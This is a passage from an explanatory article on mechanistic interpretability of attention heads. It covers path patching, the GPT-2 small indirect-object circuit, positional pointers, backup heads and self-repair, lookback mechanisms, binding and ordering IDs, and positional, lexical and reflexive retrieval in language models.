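$$\frac{(u_{\text{Ann}} - u_{\text{Bob}}) \cdot h_N}{\sigma}$$

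where $u$ is a word's unembedding vector and $h_N$ is the head's output at the final token. One run gives this number for every head, whereas patching needs a separate run for each.

Direct logit attribution mostly finds the last heads in a chain, so it can easily miss the heads that carry position. For example, a head that writes "first name" into the residual stream at "was" scores about zero if the vector it writes has no overlap with the vectors for "Ann" and "Bob", even if the model can't answer without that head.

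### Path patching

Path patching works backwards from those last heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to measure what one head sends to another. Suppose that head B copies a name to "was", and we want to know whether an earlier head A affects B's query:

1. Run the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and save every head's output on both.
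2. Run the clean prompt again with A's corrupted output. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, recompute the MLP layers, and save the query that B would now compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only B's query with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads prevents A from influencing B through a third head. The same steps can test A's effect on B's keys or values, or on the final vector. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the idea into a method for stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

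The "direct" effect of A on B may depend heavily on an MLP layer between them, because those layers still respond to the change. Testing senders only one at a time can also miss two heads that send the same information.

### Testing QK and OV separately

After path patching finds a connection into head B, the experimenter still has to find out how B uses it. Replacing only B's attention weights with those from the other prompt tests the QK half, and replacing only its values tests the OV half. If B uses order to find a name and then copies the name, information about order should affect B's output through its attention weights.

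The OV half can also be tested independently of where the head attends. Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and unembedded the result. For the heads they suspected of copying names, the same name was among the top five words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This test shows what a head would write if it attended only to the name, but not whether it attends there in a given prompt.

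### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", a kind that Zhang and Nanda later reused. The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

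The researchers started from the output and found three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend mostly from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy the name. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.) The causal mask prevents the key at "Mary" from holding the information that "John" appears again later, so the researchers looked at the query at "to" to find what steers these heads away from "John".

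Path patching found four heads that affect this query: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. They attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When the researchers patched these heads' effect on the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that operate at the second "John". Two duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Two induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous-token heads have recorded that the preceding word was "John". Both attention patterns depend on where the first "John" is, so these heads could easily pass on its position.

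In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads therefore copy position to the final token, "to", and the name movers use it to select where to attend. The answer, "Mary", arrives through the name movers' values.

### Separating the position signal from the name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John", wherever it appears, or away from the position of the first "John", whatever name is there. Both would have the same result in an ordinary prompt. To distinguish them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from a different sentence.

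The rows below show the names in each kind of sentence, using Mary and John as the original pair and Alice and Tom as the unrelated one:

| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom … Tom | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
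| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Alice … Tom | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", but inverting the token signal alone isn't. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. The formula gives too low a value in all six rows, by about 0.28 on average, so a small preference for "Mary" probably comes from elsewhere.

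The researchers then patched the duplicate token and induction heads in the same way. Changing the position signal there caused at least 88 percent of the drop they saw with the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names caused less than 8 percent. So the position signal starts with these heads. The token signal probably has a simpler source, since the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and can read the name there.

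### What the position signal turned out to be

Wang and colleagues tentatively suggested that the position signal is mostly a relative pointer, encoding how far back the first "John" is from the second. As evidence, they used S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved both mentions by the same amount. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal probably isn't the token index. It could still encode something else that a longer opening leaves unchanged, such as "the second name".

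Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a better explanation in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers removed features one at a time from the attention output of layer 5. Three features mattered for the answer, and all three seemed to respond to a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

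They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". The replacements came from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the subject. Only the repeated name's original position, before or after "and", stayed the same. This preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero gives 0 percent. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent.

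The distance between the two mentions evidently matters little. Kissane and colleagues also reject the idea of a general "second name" code, because such a code should still work when "alongside" replaces "and". I find this part less conclusive, since a model could well use "and" to work out which name is second, and fail when an unusual word takes its place.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) give evidence that the signal reaching the final token encodes whether a name came first or second. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction, and found that one or two parts accounted for most of the head's connection to name mover 9.9. They then replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction. Scaling it one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid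 the second, whichever was the right answer. The inserted vector contained no information from the prompt, so its effect can't have depended on the names or on "and".

Swapping this part of the signal between similar sentences reduced the logit difference by 97.5 percent but changed the model's choice in only 35 percent of cases, so the signal strongly affects the answer but does not fully determine it.

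The same heads also help with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and tested whether it could name the missing one. By varying three directions in the S-inhibition heads, they could move head 9.9's attention to different places in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions for individual places became small and started to break up. Setting the signal to suit the right answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 percent. The experimenters had to know the right place to set the signal, so the result shows that the later heads can use a correct signal but not that the model can produce one by itself.

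### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with answers labelled (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (". The model had to recognise the right answer and produce its letter. The full model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing.

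The researchers began with direct logit attribution. They subtracted each component's average contribution across the four letters, because a component that raises all four equally doesn't help the model choose between them. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

Patching the heads one at a time gave a different ranking from direct logit attribution, which alone would have made head 18 in layer 24 look minor. This head's total effect was much larger than its direct effect. It attends to the text of the correct answer and moves information from there to the final token, where later heads use it in their queries.

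The "correct letter" heads are among those that depend on positional information. They attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and copy the letter. Each label comes before its answer, so the causal mask prevents the "C" from holding any information about the text of answer C. The query has to pick out the right label some other way, perhaps by its place in the list.

Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and the average key. Three dimensions captured about 65 to 80 percent of the remaining variance, and the heads worked as well with these three as with all of them. The keys for the four labels formed a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching key. But any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is removed, so this geometry is as compatible with a code for the letters themselves as with a code for their positions.

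Changing the prompts gave a mixed answer:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | The heads contributed little, and the model itself did badly |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, so they matched less strongly. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads rely partly on a general code for "nth item" and partly on the specific letters A to D. The heads are unlikely to be using the token index, because the patched vectors came from questions of different lengths, so the labels had different indices.

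### Explaining why a head attended where it did

Lieberum and colleagues had to guess what the queries and keys encoded and then design prompts to test the guess. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. This is QK attribution. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the two residual streams as sums of features:

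$$x_i \approx \sum_f a_f v_f, \qquad x_j \approx \sum_g b_g v_g$$

where $v$ is a feature's direction and $a$ and $b$ are its strengths at the two tokens. Ignoring normalisation, the score then becomes

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; v_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_g$$

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at the query token and one at the key token, raises or lowers the score. Constant terms and the autoencoder's errors also contribute to the score. The researchers choose which heads to examine by calculating how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another. This calculation combines the head's attention weight with the effect of its OV half.

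They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a question about the year World War II ended, with (B) 1945 as the correct answer. The heads that carried information about B matched query features for answering a multiple-choice question with key features for a correct answer. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice. These heads find the right option because the model has marked it as correct, and they don't need its position in the list. They may be closer to the Chinchilla head that reads the answer's text than to the ones that pick out the letter.

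QK attribution can also explain why a head attends to an apparently irrelevant token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from another word to that "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08. Someone tracing the route from a plot of attention weights would have mistaken "a" for the source of the information.

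A high score doesn't guarantee a high weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. After the softmax, a score of 5 gives a weight of 0.98 against a single competing score of 1, but only 0.05 against a single competing score of 8. The researchers can calculate the contributions at all the competing tokens, but still have to look through these contributions by hand.

RoPE causes another difficulty. It places a rotation between the query and key matrices, so each term becomes

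$$a_f\, b_g\; v_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, v_g$$

and the same two features contribute different amounts at different distances. Suppose that a pair of features lies in a plane that turns by half a radian per token and contributes $4\cos(0.5\,d)$ at distance $d$. It adds 3.5 to the score at one token's distance, 0.3 at three tokens and −4.0 at six. An attribution at one distance can therefore be badly wrong at another. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the score also depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, so no feature there can represent it. The strong preference of a previous-token head for the nearest token, for example, may come mostly from the rotation.

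One remedy is to calculate each plane's contribution separately. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studied a small model in which some feature pairs should match at any distance and one pair should depend on position. Training put the position-dependent pair in a fast plane and the others in slow planes. If large models do the same, the slow planes' contributions should mostly reflect content, and the fast planes' should mostly reflect distance.

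### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues switched off all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, had become more important. Four of them already behaved much like name movers in the normal run, but their direct contribution had been small. The 5 percent drop therefore understates how much the name movers matter in the normal run.

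*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers also compensate in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation across ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

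If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, so a single correction factor wouldn't work. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair happens without a backup head. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. For example, a word with a logit of 15 gains 0.30 if the scaling increases by 2 percent. If losing the head lowers the logit by 0.51, the net drop is only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair.

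Backup heads are hard to find while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested several methods of finding the eight backup name movers, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation from the other heads. Removing one head at a time scored 0.603. Comparing the heads before and after removing the three name movers scored 0.941, but this requires knowing the main heads first.

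Compensation also affects experiments that steer attention. In one task, Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to alter the prediction. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The opposite approach, keeping only the heads in the proposed circuit, can also change how they behave. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied sentences that repeat both names. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attended about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attended more than twice as much to the subject as to the other name. The isolated circuit's success therefore doesn't show that the full model solves these sentences the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the full model chose the wrong name 23 percent of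 the time on similar sentences.

### Later layers that erase a head's output

If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 1.5, direct logit attribution still gives the head a score of 2. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, because the MLP layer then no longer subtracts 1.5. An experimenter who compared the two numbers might look for a backup head that doesn't exist.

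Rushing and Nanda found that a few MLP neurons do much of this erasing, and that which neurons do it differs from prompt to prompt. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that later layers may weaken overconfident predictions, though they didn't test this.

Measuring how much of the head's output direction remains in the residual stream after each later layer shows whether it persists. If it disappears, freezing the later layers one at a time can show which of them removed it. If the head's direct contribution to "Ann" stays the same when its input is replaced with unrelated text, that contribution can't depend on Ann having arrived first.

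### Heads with several jobs

A name such as "S-inhibition head" describes what a head does on one kind of prompt. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads have at least two jobs. They confirmed this for head 10.2 without using the features, by showing that it was the most important head in its layer both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

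Earlier work identified an early attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Its queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Switching this head off on a text full of dates could therefore cause errors unrelated to line width.

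Even when a head's role is correctly identified, it may have unexpected limits. The researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years up to 1999 in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this limit.

Behaviours that look different can also be parts of one job. The head that selects multiple-choice answers in Haiku was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues. In each case, it seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant. Its queries, keys and outputs did not form separate clusters. Luger and colleagues think it probably has one broad job, but they have no description precise enough to test on new text.

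Whether a head counts as positional can also depend on the prompt. When Urrutia and colleagues asked about the first items in their list of people and colours, the heads mostly followed content, but this changed gradually as the question moved to later items. A head that seems unaffected by position when the answer comes early in a list should therefore be tested again with the answer near the end.

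## Telling a pointer to a position from the answer itself

If patching the vector at "was" after some middle layer changes the model's answer, the vector could hold either the answer itself or a pointer, such as "the second name", that a head in a later layer uses to look up the answer. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write a position of this kind to the final token. The same ambiguity can arise whenever a model has to pick one item from several.

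A second prompt with different names can separate the two cases. The first prompt is again "Ann arrived before Bob. The first to arrive was". The second is "Cy arrived after Dee. The first to arrive was", where the answer is "Dee", the second person it mentions. Copying the vector at "was" from the second prompt into the first can then have three outcomes:

| What the copied vector holds | Answer after patching |
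|---|---|
| Nothing yet that decides between the names | Ann |
| A pointer to the second name | Bob |
| The answer itself | Dee |

"Bob" is the most informative result because it is the wrong answer to the first prompt and doesn't appear in the second. The model must have used a reference from the second prompt to find a name in the first.

### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of retrieval a lookback. Attention copies a source reference, such as a code for "second drink", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the payload, the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, such as the final one. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and compares it with keys computed from the addresses. Where the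 query matches a key, the head copies that token's payload.

The pointer and the address can differ, as long as they have a high dot product after the head multiplies the pointer by its query matrix and the address by its key matrix.

This approach makes sense because the causal mask prevents a model from using a later question when it processes the word "coffee" in a story. The model can label the word so that a later token can find it, which takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question.

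Induction heads also look back for a match, but they use only one copy of the reference, because the later token's own identity matches that copy. In a lookback, the earlier and later tokens both hold copies of a reference from another position.

### Patching the pointer in Llama-3-70B

Prakash and colleagues tested this on short stories about what people believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The experiments used 80 pairs of stories whose questions Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answered correctly.

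To find the pointer, they used a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks. In this story, Carla comes first and her cup holds tea. Both prompts ask about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. They then copied the final token's vector from the second story into the original, one layer at a time.

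Patching in layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer". Patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. In the earlier layers, the final token therefore held a pointer to the first drink, which the model followed to the first drink in the original story, but by layer 56 the token held the word itself.

This design also rules out the possibility that the final token held only "Carla" and "cup". In that case, the patch would have changed nothing, because the original story asks about the same person and container.

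The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question. In the first, the final token uses codes for the order of the character and the container to find the matching drink, and copies the code for that drink's order. In the second, it uses this code to find the drink again and copies the word. Prakash and colleagues located the stages as follows:

| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
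| Order of each character and container | Their own tokens | 20–34 |
| Addresses, with the order of the drink as payload | The drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the right drink | Final token | 34–52 |
| The word for the drink | Final token | from 56 |

The test for the addresses swapped the story's two sentences without changing any words, so "beer" became the second drink instead of the first. It then moved the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from one version to the same words in the other, which kept the words in place but changed their order codes. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the model's answer to the other drink.

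The test for the source reference relied on its two copies, the address and the pointer. Replacing only the vectors at the characters and containers hardly changed the answer, because both copies changed with the source and still matched. Freezing the vectors at the drinks during the same replacement kept the address fixed, so only the pointer changed and the model chose the wrong drink. An ordinary patching experiment, which lets all later tokens respond, would have missed the source.

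A gap between the layers where patching works can also be a sign of a lookback. Some of the stories state whether one character can see the other's actions. Patching the tokens of that sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the later tokens worked after layer 31. In between, only patching both together worked, probably because each patch alone changes only one of the two copies, so the pointer and address no longer match.

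The main pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where it also held for stories with three characters. On BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, patches in layers 33 to 51 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama moved the pointer, and patches after layer 59 carried the answer. But the pointer occupied quite different directions in the vector than in the simpler stories. A direction found on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another, even when the model uses the same kind of pointer.

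### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

The idea that a model attaches matching labels to related words goes back to Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave LLaMA-30B prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where one of them lives. The model has to connect each person to the right country, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds a shared label, or binding ID, to both:

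$$x_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b(k), \qquad x_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + b'(k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair, and $b(k)$ and $b'(k)$ are the vectors that mark it. The two vectors can differ as long as the model can match them.

If this is right, swapping the labels of the two countries should make the model give the wrong city, and swapping the labels of the names as well should correct it. The researchers estimated the difference between the labels from 500 samples and added or subtracted it. The results fit the prediction closely:

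| Question about | No change | Country labels swapped | Name labels swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| The second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The numbers are accuracies. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, accuracy was 0.88 with labels from the same task, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruit, and only 0.47 with labels from a task with longer biographical descriptions. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

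Changing the rotary position indices of the names or countries made little difference, which rules out looking up the answer by token index. Binding IDs could still be labels based on order, because the model had already computed them before the researchers changed the indices.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels do largely reflect order. They used lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the vectors at the box named in each question and looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction separated the boxes by their place in the list. Dai and colleagues call this code an ordering ID.

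They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. It was still "map" after three steps, then changed to "string" after four, skipping "coat". The model therefore seems to store each position in the order as a range on a continuous scale, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next.

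Adding filler words to the start of the prompt changed the token index of every box, but the position along this direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler and still correlated strongly with order. When the researchers rewrote the list so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, a matching order code remained at both. The code therefore mainly represents which item came first, second or third, and the model can use it to connect items that have the same place in the order.

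Dai and colleagues examined only the token in the question, so they could not say how the code arose or which heads used it. The lookback experiments later explained much of this. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) suggests that one order code may be too simple for texts with several facts about each person. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, two numbers could be read from a small part of the vector at each fact, one for the person and one for the kind of fact, much like the row and column of a cell in a table.

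### Heads that pass a position along

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified heads that carry this kind of code. They used the same kind of list, with seven boxes, in the original Llama 7B. Path patching and pruning left 72 heads in four groups:

1. Structure readers work at the earlier mention of the box and collect information from its part of the list.
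2. Position detectors work at the box's label in the question and copy this information there.
3. Position transmitters carry the result to the final token.
4. Value fetchers use it in their queries to find the object, and copy the object's name.

The first three groups of heads pass the information on through their values, and the last group uses it to select the position it reads from. With all the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit was right 66 percent of the time, the same as the full model, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

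To find out what each group carried, the researchers patched its outputs between two lists. The original puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. They changed the question in the second prompt so that each possible message would lead to a different answer:

| Box named in the other question | If the heads carry | Expected answer |
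|---|---|---|
| B | The object | Cup |
| Y, which exists only in the original | The label | Pot |
| C | The position | Cross |

About 70 percent of the position detectors and transmitters carried position, and all the value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers fit none of the three descriptions well, so their name is based on where they attend. Three fine-tuned versions of the model used the same groups in the same roles. The two trained on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time, and copying their value fetchers' outputs into the original model was alone enough to give it the same accuracy.

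### Three ways to retrieve an item

These studies all point to retrieval by position, but mostly with short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of related words in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on every model and ten tasks on two of them. They propose that models combine three mechanisms:

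- **Positional** retrieval looks for the group in a given place, such as the second.
- **Lexical** retrieval looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
- **Reflexive** retrieval uses a pointer that came from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

In ordinary prompts all three lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts like these:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Other prompt |
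|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

They then copied the final token's vector from the other prompt into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. A positional pointer would refer to the second group, because Ann is second in the other prompt. The second group in the original is Joe's, so the model would answer "jam". A lexical pointer would refer to the group containing Ann, so the model would answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original. A reflexive pointer would refer to "pie" itself, which is in Pete's group in the original, so the model would answer "pie". If the model answered "tea", the patch would have had no effect.

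This design can detect a mixture that the experiments with belief stories could not. It also shows that a patch producing the other prompt's answer can be ambiguous, because "pie" here could come from a reflexive pointer or from a vector that already contains the answer.

### Results with twenty groups

With 20 groups, position determined nearly all the answers when the patched pointer referred to the first or last group, but only about 20 percent when it referred to a group in the middle. Lexical and reflexive retrieval explained much of the rest, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that the positional pointer indicated. The positional information therefore seemed to be approximate.

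Gur-Arieh and colleagues described this with a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional pointer's group, $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ depends on where that group is in the list. Of the other two terms, one adds weight only to the lexical pointer's group, $i_L$, and the other only to the reflexive pointer's group, $i_R$. With 20 possible values for each pointer, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations, and the researchers ran 150 patches for each. They fitted the weights and the width to 70 percent of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing.

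The fitted curve was narrow at the start, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end. The full formula reached an average score of 0.95 in Gemma 2 2B, which is the source of the reported 95 percent agreement. The score measures how similar two probability distributions are, with 1 for identical ones, not the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly.

The table gives the scores for a task in which each group has three words: a musician, a kind of music and an instrument. The columns show which of the three the question asks for.

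| What the formula includes | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only a blurred position | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Only an exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| No preference for any group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

An exact position does worse on average than no preference, partly because of how the measure treats confident predictions. If the model divides its answers evenly among three neighbouring groups, a prediction that puts everything on one of them scores only 0.54, even though it is in the right area. A blurred position is a fairer comparison, and it scores 0.76 on average. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from blurring the position, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

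The mechanisms also affect one another. When the lexical pointer's group is close to the positional pointer's, the lexical effect becomes stronger and the positional one weaker. A nearby reflexive pointer weakens the lexical effect. The formula adds the three terms, so it leaves out these interactions, but it still fits well.

All these percentages come from prompts where the mechanisms disagree. They measure how often each mechanism determines the answer then, not how much it contributes to an ordinary answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently chose the group that both indicated.

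### Why the causal mask calls for a reflexive route

Lexical retrieval works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list, so the token "tea" can attend to "Tim" and store the name as an address. A query containing "Tim" then matches the key at "tea", and the head copies the answer.

The question "Who loves tea?" is harder. The answer is "Tim", but the causal mask prevents the token "Tim" from attending to "tea". Its key can't show that Tim loves tea, so a query containing "tea" has nothing to match there. The model can still use a roundabout route:

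1. At the "tea" in the list, attention stores a pointer that comes from "Tim".
2. The "tea" in the question attends to the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer.
3. The final token copies the pointer from there.
4. A head at the final token uses the pointer to find "Tim" and copies the name.

The pointer starts at "Tim" and ends by leading back to it, which is why the researchers call it reflexive.

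The mask alone doesn't make this solution necessary. The "tea" in the list could store the name "Tim" itself, and a later token could copy it without attending to "Tim". The model could also use position, since "Tim" can hold the code for "fourth group" without any information about tea. The reflexive route is necessary only if the model reads the answer from the answer's own token and position is too imprecise to locate that token.

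For groups in the middle of the list, the model relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the question asked for the first word in a group, mainly on lexical retrieval when it asked for the last, and on both when it asked for the second of three. Removing the lexical term from the formula lowered the score by 0.01 for the first word and 0.19 for the third. Removing the reflexive term lowered it by 0.26 for the first word and 0.02 for the third.

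Attention knockout on a task about objects in boxes supports the indirect route. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after it. When the answer came before that word in the list, blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came after it, blocking the word in the question from attending to any of the listed items, in every layer, still left accuracy at 90 percent. Unlike a reflexive pointer, which has to come from the list, lexical retrieval needs only the word in the question.

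### Telling a reflexive pointer from the answer

In the example, a reflexive pointer and the answer itself would both make the model output "pie". To separate them, the researchers changed "pie" to "cod" in the other prompt, so that its answer was a word that did not appear in the original. A vector that contained the answer would now make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original prompt.

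When the researchers patched the layer just before retrieval, the model didn't output "cod". It used position instead, choosing a group near the one the positional pointer indicated. When they patched one layer later, where the vector already held the word itself, the model did output "cod", so it wasn't simply avoiding words that aren't in the prompt.

A knockout experiment gave the same result. With "pie" back in both prompts, the researchers patched the final token and also stopped it from attending to "pie" in the original prompt. Doing this before retrieval prevented the model from answering "pie", but doing it one layer later made no difference.

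These two checks also help with the Ann and Bob prompts. "Dee" is absent from the first prompt, so if patching makes the model output "Dee", the vector must already contain the name. An answer of "Bob" is harder to interpret when there are only two people, because "the second name" and "the name that isn't first" both refer to Bob. A longer list can distinguish between these descriptions.

### Why the middle of a list is weak

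Language models often use information from the middle of a long prompt less well than information from either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a blurred position code may help explain it. They first checked whether the number of groups or the length of the prompt was responsible by padding shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

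Length itself had an effect when the padding became extreme. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Lexical retrieval also weakened, so the model had to rely more on a position code that was itself less precise.

A simpler explanation for some of the advantage at the ends could be that there is no group beyond them to select by mistake. Suppose a pointer is one place too early 20 percent of the time and one place too late 20 percent of the time. For a group in the middle, the model is then right 60 percent of the time. For the last group, it is right 80 percent of the time if it selects that group whenever the pointer goes too far. This effect is probably too small to explain a fall to 20 percent, but it would appear even if the code were equally precise everywhere.

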